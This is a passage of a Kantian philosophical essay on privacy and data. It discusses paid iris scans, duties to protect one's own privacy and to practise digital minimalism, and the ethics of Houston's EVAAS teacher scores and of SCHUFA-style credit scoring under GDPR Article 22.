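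A defender of the ban could reply that it is meant to ensure the choice is really the seller's. The ANPD cannot interview everyone who walks into a scanning shop. If most of them do not know what they are agreeing to, or cannot afford to refuse, the ban prevents many invalid agreements but also some valid ones. People who come without being paid are also more likely to want a World ID. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on how many sellers are like the cleaner, and it would no longer hold if the company explained the scheme well and paid people who were not in need.

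Another reply draws on the philosopher Simon Rippon, who argues that merely having an option, such as the option to sell, can harm people even if they do not use it. A cashier at a remote filling station is safer without a key to the safe, because robbers then have no reason to threaten him. Similarly, if poor people could sell their kidneys, creditors might expect them to do so before asking for relief. Mainz doubts this, because governments that allow prostitution do not normally expect people to try it before claiming benefits.

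His answer works less well for World IDs, which become more useful to websites as more people have them. If enough people take the tokens, websites may start to require a World ID, and people who turned down the money will need a scan anyway. The cleaner's sale would then help narrow her neighbour's choices. Kant's philosophy of law can take this into account, because it limits each person's freedom for the sake of everyone else's. But forbidding banks and shops to insist on a World ID would address the problem more directly than forbidding the company to pay people to get one.

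Neither reply does anything about the cleaner's lack of money. Kant thought a state may tax the wealthy to support people who cannot meet their most basic needs (6:326). If Brazil did enough of this, she could turn down the tokens without falling behind on her rent, and there would be less reason to doubt her consent if she took them.

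## A duty to protect one's own privacy

A duty to protect one's own privacy might give the cleaner in São Paulo a moral reason to refuse payment for an iris scan, even if it cannot justify Brazil's ban on such payments. The American philosopher and lawyer Anita Allen thinks people have this duty.

### Allen's argument

Allen (2013), in *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy?*, describes a "Great Privacy Give-Away" in which people hand more and more information about themselves to friends and strangers. She asks whether this can be morally wrong as well as imprudent. Practical reasons alone would not make it morally wrong, she notes, just as we should all try to eat vegetables but have no moral duty to do so.

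She argues that people have duties to themselves, and that one of these is to limit what they disclose. She offers three possible grounds for this duty:

- **Utility:** disclosure can damage a person's reputation and future opportunities.
- **Virtue:** modesty, reserve and temperance are good traits.
- **Kantian grounds:** publishing sensitive facts may show a lack of self-respect, or close off options that a person needs in order to live freely.

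Allen adds that people also have duties to protect their own privacy for the sake of others. Her genome, for example, is largely the same as her siblings', and her bank account number is also her husband's.

Allen calls her view Kantian in flavour and does not claim that Kant held it. She is right not to, since she believes in a duty to promote one's own happiness, which Kant rejected because everyone wants happiness anyway (6:386). The point about future options is closest to Kant, because it concerns our capacity to set and pursue ends. A student who posts about her drug use at 19 may find at 30 that no employer will interview her. But if the duty is to keep options open, it depends on other people's prejudices. A gay man in a hostile town would keep more options open by hiding whom he loves, and it seems wrong to say that he owes this to himself. Allen says in a footnote that the duty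 need not cover whatever makes others uncomfortable, but she gives no test for telling the cases apart.

Allen's main example is Anthony Weiner, a member of Congress who resigned in 2011 after sending sexually suggestive pictures of himself to young women he did not know, one of them aged 17. She concludes that he violated a duty to himself, although in *What Must We Hide* (2012) she had called the ethics of his revelations "somewhat debatable". The example is a poor test of whether people have a duty to themselves to protect their own privacy, because his duties to the women who received the pictures explain most of what was wrong.

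Another of Allen's examples isolates the question better. A man emails his coworkers that he has colon cancer and will be away for treatment, which Allen finds unobjectionable. She then imagines him also sending them, unasked, a diary containing photographs of his surgical wounds, his scans and an account of his feelings during months of chemotherapy. She thinks this raises ethical concerns because of the coworkers' discomfort and the man's damaged reputation, poor judgement and "loss of dignity". But nobody can lose dignity in Kant's sense by sending an email, so Allen must mean dignified bearing, which belongs to her argument from virtue. The man might also have a good reason for sending the diary, such as making the illness less frightening to the next person who gets it.

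### Can people release themselves?

The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that duties to oneself are impossible, because whoever holds the right matching a duty can waive it, as a lender can cancel a debt. Anyone who owed a duty to themselves would also hold that right, so they could release themselves at will and would not be bound. Kant had already raised this problem (6:417). He replied that people can regard themselves both as natural beings and as free beings, and that as free beings they are under an obligation to the humanity in their own person (6:418).

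Allen finds Kant's solution obscure and gives two replies of her own. The first is that people often say "I owe it to myself", and a moral theory should account for this rather than dismiss it. This is weak evidence, since people also say that they owe themselves a holiday. Her better reply is that Singer models morality too closely on law, where someone can usually waive a claim. Kant gives a counterexample when he writes that people cannot give up their claim to respect from others (6:464). If some duties between two people still bind after a waiver, as Fahmy also thinks, the possibility of a waiver does not rule out duties to oneself. The philosopher Henry Richardson suggested to Allen that she speak of duties *regarding* oneself, which avoids Singer's puzzle because nobody has to hold a claim against themselves.

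These replies show that duties to oneself are possible, but privacy still looks like something people may waive. In *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?* (2021), Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro, two Kantians who defend such duties, even illustrate Singer's idea of a waivable right with someone who posts details of their private life. But a person can waive a right and still violate a duty to themselves. If I post a photograph, I give up my complaint against people who look at it, but I may still have been wrong to post it. Allen therefore needs a separate reason why a particular disclosure fails to respect the humanity of the person who makes it.

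Allen describes a libertarian who would deny that people have a duty to protect their own privacy. She imagines a writer who reveals his income and debts in a newspaper, someone who tells every willing coworker about an ugly divorce, a breast cancer patient who posts photographs from before and after surgery, and a public figure who publishes his genome for research. The libertarian sees these as bad judgement or bad taste at most. Allen answers that people who are careless with their own data help to sustain business practices that harm others. That may be true, but it supports only a duty to others, so it doesn't challenge the libertarian's view of what people owe themselves.

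### Kant on openness and reserve

Kant had a stricter view of honesty than most people, and he thought that liars violate a duty to themselves (6:429). In *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant*, Anderson-Gold (2010) considers whether he therefore expected people to tell everything, and whether only people with something to hide want privacy. As her title indicates, she connects reticence with respect and counts it among the virtues.

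Kant himself rejects the inference in a letter he drafted in 1792. Maria von Herbert, an Austrian student of his philosophy, had written to him in despair because a man she loved had turned cold when she admitted to a long-standing lie. Langton's *Maria von Herbert's Challenge to Kant* reproduces the correspondence. Kant told Herbert that a reticent person tells the truth but not all of it, while a dishonest person says what they know to be false. He wrote that we cannot expect complete frankness because everyone fears being despised if they reveal themselves completely.

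Herbert's next letter shows how hard it can be to apply the distinction. She still called what she had done a lie, but described it as "keeping something back" out of consideration for the friendship. *Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006) defends Kant against Langton's objections by arguing that lying necessarily deceives but reticence need not, since one can let another person remain ignorant. On this view, a man who doesn't mention his cancer at work is reticent, but he lies if he says he is going on holiday when he is going into hospital.

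In Kant's view, friends need both openness and reserve. He defines moral friendship as complete confidence between two people in sharing their secret judgements and feelings, as far as mutual respect allows (6:471). People feel a strong need to reveal themselves to someone, even with no further purpose. But they fear that others will misuse what they learn, so they keep to themselves much of what they think about their acquaintances, the government and religion (6:471–472). Kant compares love to attraction and respect to repulsion, and says that even the best friends should not become too familiar with each other (6:470).

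Kant's warning about misuse is mostly prudential, but in his remark about familiarity he treats some distance as a condition of respect. This supports an obligation to keep some things to oneself, but gives little guidance on which things.

The duty is clearer for people who want to find out about others. Kant calls the urge to spy on other people's morals an offensive form of curiosity, which everyone may rightly resist as a violation of the respect owed to them (6:466). He also says we should draw a veil over other people's faults. *The morality of gossip* develops a related Kantian view, on which gossip is wrong when it fails to show people the concern and respect they deserve, including the people one gossips with.

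Kant writes that people *may* resist spying, but Allen needs a duty, not just a permission. His ban on servility comes closer, since he tells people not to let others trample on their rights with impunity (6:436). Suppose a lodger lets his landlord read his letters because he believes a man like him has no business objecting. He fails to respect himself even if the letters contain nothing sensitive. A woman who posts her own letters online because she enjoys the replies may reveal far more without failing to respect herself. On this reading, the duty to oneself concerns one's standing to refuse, and a person can meet it while disclosing a great deal.

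### The duty to be a digital minimalist

Aylsworth and Castro start from distraction rather than disclosure. They define a digital minimalist as someone who uses digital technology intentionally, so that it does not conflict with their ends. They take the term from Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wants people to limit themselves to a few carefully chosen online activities, but they ask for less than he does. In brief, they argue:

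1. Humanity, meaning rational agency, has dignity.
2. Whatever has dignity ought to be respected as an end and never treated merely as a means.
3. If so, people have an imperfect duty to cultivate and protect their own rational agency.
4. If they have that duty, they ought to adopt digital minimalism as an end.
5. Therefore, they ought to adopt digital minimalism as an end.

The first three premises are close to Kant, who thought that people should develop their talents. When Aylsworth and Castro say that phones threaten autonomy, they mean personal autonomy, which fits what Kant calls humanity. But they also say that Kant compares autonomy to a shining jewel, and in that passage (4:394) he is praising the good will, which would keep its worth even if it achieved nothing. Someone who cannot get through a chapter without checking Instagram may have as good a will as anyone.

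The fourth premise depends on how phones affect people. Aylsworth and Castro cite a 2019 survey in which the average user unlocked their phone 96 times a day, and a 2018 survey in which 39 per cent of respondents, and 60 per cent of users aged 18 to 34, said they used their phones too much. *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy* (Aylsworth and Castro 2024) adds a 2022 Gallup poll in which nearly 60 per cent of American adults said the same, as did 81 per cent of smartphone users under 30.

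The number of unlocks shows little, since people also unlock their phones to read a map or call their mother. The complaints about overuse are more relevant because they suggest that phone use conflicts with people's own ends. But they do not show that phones weaken the capacity to pursue those ends, which is the more worrying claim. To support it, Aylsworth and Castro rely partly on a study in which people who checked apps because of notifications took four times as long over a task as those who did not. The people who checked may have been less interested in the task to begin with. Aylsworth and Castro also cite Nir Eyal's *Hooked* on how expected rewards suppress judgement, but the book promotes a method for designing habit-forming apps, so it is not the best source on how well that method works.

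A Facebook experiment they discuss in the 2024 book gives them stronger support. In 2018 economists offered users money to give up the site for four weeks, and users wanted about $180 on average. Most of those who gave it up reported being happier, and they used Facebook much less afterwards. This suggests that their earlier use was partly a habit they did not endorse after trying life without it. The gain in well-being matched what one would expect from about $30,000 more in annual income, but reported well-being tends to rise slowly with income, so the effect may be smaller than it sounds. The experiment also concerned only one website, and greater happiness does not show that users could concentrate better.

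On this evidence, the fourth premise is plausible for people whose phones regularly get in the way of what they want to do. The duty requires little of anyone else. Aylsworth and Castro allow people latitude in how they fulfil it, and they accept that a phone can help, for instance by reminding someone to exercise.

Even a strict digital minimalist may have little privacy. A man who deliberately spends ten minutes a day on a dating app may reveal more about himself than a teenager who watches chess videos all evening. Concerns about attention and privacy overlap mainly because companies funded by advertising want both people's attention and their data.

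### Other people's attention

Aylsworth and Castro (2022), in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist*, argue for a corresponding duty to others, which is to be an attention ecologist, someone who promotes digital minimalism in other people. In their book, they apply this duty to parents, teachers and close friends under the requirement to treat people as ends, and to employers and app developers under the ban on using people merely as means. In one of their cases, Monica feels compelled to drop her work whenever Slack, an office messaging service, notifies her of a new message.

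*The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others I*, a chapter of the book, defends this duty against an objection drawn from Kant. He held that nobody can have a duty to make another person perfect, because a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends by their own idea of duty (6:386). One answer is that people can remove obstacles for others without choosing ends for them. If Monica's manager stops expecting replies within five minutes, Monica still decides how to use the uninterrupted time. Parents and teachers may go further, because children are still developing the capacities they need to set their own ends. In his lectures on education, Kant said that schools must never tolerate distractions.

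*The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others II* discusses whether the state may regulate the attention economy. Under Kant's philosophy of law, the state would need to show that companies hinder people's external freedom. Notifications that people can switch off hardly hinder it, though deceptive design might.

### Users, companies and work that requires exposure

Allen says her argument does not let Big Data or government "off the hook", even if it may seem to blame users for what companies do to them. She adds that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Most people cannot negotiate an app's terms or follow what happens to their data. She compares companies that protect privacy to manufacturers who help customers use circular saws responsibly by fitting safety devices.

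Her reply works as long as the two duties stay separate. An open window does not excuse a burglar. People can also lose privacy without being careless. The woman whose clinic sent Meta a record of her visit was looking for medical information and had no reason to suspect that she was disclosing anything to an advertising company.

A more pessimistic objection is that self-protection no longer achieves anything. Khawaja (2024) discusses the philosopher Firmin DeBrabander's reluctant case for learning to live without privacy, which rests partly on the claim that resistance is futile because Big Data already has our data. If that were true, a duty to withhold data from large companies would be pointless. But companies do not learn about next year's illness or a new address from old records. The objection also does not apply to Allen's examples of what people tell coworkers and strangers, over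 which they still have a good deal of control.

The duty requires less of people who cannot earn a living without giving up some privacy. A delivery rider whose employer tracks her location all day can switch the app off after her shift, and perhaps join others in asking for better terms. If she would lose her job by refusing to be tracked, she does not fail in self-respect by agreeing, as long as she does not come to think she has no right to object. Most of the responsibility then lies with the employer, who decides how much tracking the job needs.

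Performers and memoirists choose exposure more freely. Aylsworth and Castro's leading example comes from Esther Povitsky, a comedian who says she buys books, opens them, blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. They use her remark to show how phones undermine people's ends, but she was also telling strangers about a weakness as part of her work. Kant's distinction between reticence and dishonesty fits her case better than a general duty to disclose less. She may tell the audience about the books and keep quiet about the rest of her life, as long as what she presents as true is true.

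## Computer scores for teachers and borrowers

Teachers and borrowers have limited say in what a school district or a bank concludes from records about them. In Houston, a secret formula helped to decide which teachers kept their jobs. In Germany and Austria, companies have refused people loans and even phone contracts because of credit agencies' scores. The people affected mostly wanted to know how the data had counted against them and whether the data were right.

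### How Houston scored its teachers

In the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. From 2012 to 2014 this measure made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district bought the ratings from SAS, a software company whose system is called the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS).

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, outlines the calculation. SAS compares the average growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The result, called the Teacher Gain Index, determines the teacher's rating.

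| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short of the state average. If the standard error is 1 point for one teacher and 2 points for the other, their indices are −3 and −1.5, so SAS rates the first "well below" and the second only "below". Indices of −2.01 and −1.99 also get different ratings, although an expert witness for the teachers said there is no meaningful difference between them.

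That line mattered because the district defined ineffective teachers by these scores. In 2012 it made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but 20 to 25 per cent of them left in each of the next few years. The union's president identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had ended over low scores, although all of them resigned, retired or moved to another post without a termination hearing. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reports that another teacher, Daniel Santos, had won awards for his work when EVAAS rated him ineffective. He had good reason to want to check the score, although the awards do not prove that it was wrong.

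### Why the teachers could not check

SAS treated its formulas and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. The district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

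The district also told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas called this "house-of-cards fragility". Since each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not be sure of her own without checking everyone's data.

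The union and nine teachers sued. When someone has a legal claim to a public job, the US Constitution forbids the employer to take it away without due process, which includes a real chance to show that the employer's reasons are mistaken. Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and so could not be retested, which an appeals court found unfair. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because experts agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching.

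The district objected that teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that a public body must give up a policy that relies on secret algorithms incompatible with due process, while SAS may keep its secrets.

Smith's opinion of May 2017 allowed the due process claim to go ahead without deciding it, and rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", he wrote, and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. He found that teachers could not check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly, not that the scores were generally wrong.

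American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled that October. According to the national teachers' union, the AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 towards the legal costs.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

European law has a rule about such decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are three exceptions:

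- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- a law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person give their own view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted the article in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries that she said were false. SCHUFA told her the score and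 roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German judges' finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave borrowers with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency would not owe them one because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had reached the score.

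The ruling did not ban credit scoring. It left the German court to decide whether a German statute validly authorised SCHUFA's practice. Its reasoning rests on the wording and purpose of the GDPR and does not mention dignity, so it does not use the object formula.

### The right to an explanation

In a later case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

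The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it need not disclose the algorithm (summarized in CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). People must be able to tell which of their data the agency used. If the agency believes the information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

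The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Lenders could then use the contract exception more easily, though borrowers would keep the right to contest the result.

### Rubel, Castro and Pham on autonomy

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham discuss the Houston case in their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021). In the chapter *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, they combine two accounts of autonomy. The psychological part, from John Christman, requires that people can form and examine their own values and would not feel alienated from them after thinking about them at length. The social part, from Marina Oshana, requires that people have enough security, money and independence from others to live by their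 values.

Oshana imagines a woman who leaves every important decision to her husband. She has thought about this life and is happy with it, but she has neither the skills nor the money to change it. She seems to meet Christman's conditions for autonomy, but Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not choose between the two accounts, because they think both identify things that matter morally.

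Both accounts concern personal autonomy, not autonomy in Kant's sense. A teacher who loses her job because of a typing error has less power over her life, but her will is just as capable of giving itself the moral law.

Rubel, Castro and Pham draw on Kant in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* to explain what people owe to one another. They start with Korsgaard's argument that valuing one's own humanity commits one to valuing everyone's. They add the Formula of Humanity, Parfit's principle of rational consent, and Scanlon's view that moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. From these they derive the Reasonable Endorsement Test, which an action passes only if it fits principles that everyone subjected to the action "could reasonably endorse".

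This is a test of possible consent, like those in O'Neill's and Hill's readings of Kant, but the word "reasonably" means that other people's burdens also count. A teacher who is bad at her job would rather keep it, but she could still endorse a rule that removes bad teachers, because the rule is a fair term of cooperation with the pupils. The test is therefore closer to Kant's political question of whether a whole people could agree to a law than to his objection to the false promise.

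Rubel and colleagues cite Kant's principle that an action must be able to coexist with everyone's freedom (6:230) as part of the *Groundwork* and treat it as a principle of morally right action in general. It comes from the *Metaphysics of Morals* and concerns what the law may enforce. The mistake matters little to their argument because Kant is only one of several ways they offer to justify their test. They also say that a follower of John Stuart Mill could arrive at respect for autonomy from a concern for well-being.

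### Applying the test

Four things determine whether people could reasonably endorse a scoring system. The first is its reliability. The second is whether people are responsible for what it measures. If one teacher scores badly because she set unsuitable work and another because her classroom has no air conditioning, only the first teacher is responsible for her score. The third is the stakes, because teachers might welcome even an unreliable score if it reached them privately as feedback. The fourth is whether the system puts an unjustified extra burden on some people.

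To show that a reliable system can still fail on the last point, Rubel and colleagues imagine a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Of those it rates high-risk, 80 per cent reoffend, whatever their race. But the police search Black people more often, so the tool rates 200 of 300 Black defendants high-risk and only 50 of 150 white defendants. Since a fifth of each high-risk group does not reoffend, the tool wrongly rates 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13 per cent) and 10 of the 150 white defendants (7 per cent) high-risk.

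They conclude that Houston's teachers could not reasonably endorse EVAAS, because their jobs were at stake and a clerical error, for which they were not responsible, could ruin a score. They also cite an analysis of EVAAS in Ohio, where two-thirds of school districts with little poverty had positive scores and two-thirds of those with high poverty had negative ones. This might mean that the scores penalise people for teaching poor children, or that poorer districts find it harder to hire good teachers. If the second explanation is right, the scores could be accurate and still discourage good teachers from working where pupils most need them.

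Part of their case is less secure. They write that the scores were the sole basis for removing teachers. The district denied this, although the court thought the district's records suggested otherwise. They also take the court's phrase about a house of cards to show that EVAAS was unreliable. A system in which one error can spread is fragile, but how often its scores are wrong depends on how many errors there are and how much they change each score. Nobody in Houston could find this out, and that seems a sufficient reason to reject the system for decisions about people's careers.

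Rubel and colleagues do not discuss SCHUFA, so applying their test to it goes beyond their work. Borrowers have reason to accept some kind of scoring, because lenders who cannot tell who will repay may charge everyone more. Responsibility also matters less here than in Houston. If illness leaves a man unable to repay through no fault of his own, a lender can turn him down without blaming him, whereas a school that calls a teacher ineffective is criticising her work.

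Borrowers could not reasonably endorse a score that rests on false entries they cannot find, or one that penalises them for where they live. German law already forbids scores based only on addresses. The stakes also differ, since a family that cannot get a mortgage loses more than someone who has to look for another phone contract. By this test, OQ had a good complaint about the secrecy, whether or not her score was accurate.

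### Why consent does not settle it

A lender could ask every applicant to tick a box agreeing to automated scoring. If all lenders do this, someone who needs a loan will tick it whatever they think of the scoring. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* gives similar examples from work. An employer might threaten to dismiss an employee who refuses unpaid overtime, or lie that the company will fail without it. More subtly, he might keep asking until the employee, who sees few other jobs, comes to believe that she wants to help. In each case, the employee's agreement is not good evidence that the arrangement respects her.

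Scoring people without their consent is not necessarily wrong either. If every teacher could refuse to be appraised, pupils would have to stay with the teachers who most needed appraisal. The GDPR likewise lets a statute authorise automated decisions without people's consent, and it lets people who do consent contest the result.

### Reasons that a person can contest

A bank that refuses someone a loan is declining to deal with them, and it is hard to describe that as using them. The ban on using people merely as means therefore has little bearing on the refusal, though it may apply to an agency that earns money from the applicant's data. A Kantian who thinks OQ and the Houston teachers had a right to reasons has to rely on the requirement to treat people as ends.

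Kant thought that we must respect people in their use of reason. When they seem mistaken, we should assume their view contains some truth and look for it, rather than dismiss the view as absurd (6:463). A district that declares a teacher ineffective and gives her no way to answer does not do this. Treating people as ends does not always require an explanation, however. Someone who turns down a dinner invitation need not say why, and Kant did not think anyone has a right to a loan.

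The duty to give reasons is therefore most plausible when a decision rests on a claim about someone who may be able to correct it. The person who declines a dinner invitation makes no such claim. But CK might have recognized a false entry at once if anyone had shown it to her.

*What We Informationally Owe Each Other* (2021), another chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy*, argues that access to information is integral to respecting autonomy. Rubel and colleagues think people need information to act effectively and to understand their situation, even when they cannot change it. The second need explains why a teacher who has already found another job may still want to know what went wrong.

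It is harder to say how much information is enough. The explanation the Court required for CK would let a borrower spot a debt that is not hers. A similar explanation might not have helped a Houston teacher, because the error could have been in another teacher's data, which she had no right to see. An independent auditor with access to all the data could have checked the scores for her. If SAS had allowed such an audit, the district could have protected its teachers without publishing the formula.

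### Are human officials any better?

Head teachers also make judgements they cannot fully explain. One may overrate a teacher who flatters him, or mark down a lesson because he is tired. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss IMPACT, a similar scheme in Washington, DC. The city dismissed roughly the bottom 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and the bottom 5 per cent in 2011. Such a scheme gives little weight to how well a teacher gets on with administrators, which could lead to better teaching. If a score makes fewer mistakes than a head teacher, it seems perverse to insist on the head teacher's judgement out of respect for the teachers he misjudges.

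The evidence on teachers gives little reason to think that the scores make fewer mistakes. The American Statistical Association has said that in most studies teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores, and that rankings based on those scores are unstable. Alyson Perschke, a Washington teacher, did so well when evaluators watched her lessons that they asked to film her as a model for others, but her value-added score pulled her overall rating down to average. Credit scores may do better because lenders eventually learn whether people repaid, whereas nobody has an agreed measure of good teaching to check EVAAS scores against.

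The two also differ in how people can challenge them. Texas law lets a teacher facing dismissal cross-examine the witnesses against her, so she can ask a head teacher which lesson he saw and whether he stayed to the end. If his answers are evasive, a hearing examiner can take that into account. Nobody from the district could have answered similar questions about an EVAAS score.

A score need not be simple enough for everyone to follow. Few air traffic controllers understand the chemistry of a drug test, but a second laboratory can repeat the test. If independent experts could check a score in the same way, and it were clearly wrong less often than head teachers, teachers might reasonably prefer it.

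Having a person review a score makes it open to challenge only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer. The Houston teachers alleged that the school district told supervisors to bring classroom ratings into line with the scores, which the district denied. In the SCHUFA case, bank staff who saw a low score almost always refused the loan.

### Data and desert

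Anyone who wants scores to reflect only what people are responsible for faces what philosophers call the Epistemological Problem. People deserve rewards for what they can take credit for, but nature and society influence everything they do, so an institution must somehow isolate their own contribution. In *Kant, (Big) Data and Privacy*, Baiasu defends a reading of Kant's theory of justice on which desert matters, especially for equal opportunities. He suggests that new ways of collecting and analysing data could help with the problem, but recognises that they also threaten privacy. He therefore examines what Kant's account of privacy implies for using data in this way.

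The Houston case shows how the two aims can conflict. To separate a teacher's work from her pupils' circumstances, a district would want to know which children are hungry, homeless or have a parent in prison. It might also want to know whether the teacher spent the winter caring for a dying father. These facts could make the rating fairer, but most employers should not collect them.

A right to contest the rating reduces this conflict. The teacher can mention her father if she thinks it will help, or keep him out of it and accept the rating. If she explains her results by talking about her pupils' families, they do not have that choice, so even a fair hearing needs limits on what people may disclose about others.

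Kant doubted that anyone could measure precisely what people deserve. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he writes that the real merit and guilt of actions, even our own, remain hidden from us. Nobody can tell how much is due to freedom and how much to temperament or good fortune, so nobody can judge with complete justice (A551/B579). More data would not remove this doubt, because it is about what any observation can reveal. When he defends equal opportunity, he says people should be able to reach any rank to which their talent, industry and luck can take them (8:292), and he does not ask the state to correct for luck.

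This passage makes it harder to base a demand for precise measures of desert on Kant, although Baiasu could reply that even a rough measure is better than rewarding people for their connections. An institution can also make a more limited claim. A school district needs to know much less about a teacher to tell her only that her pupils improved less than average than to tell her what she deserves. Below-average improvement might be a good reason to offer her a mentor, but it is not enough to justify dismissing her.
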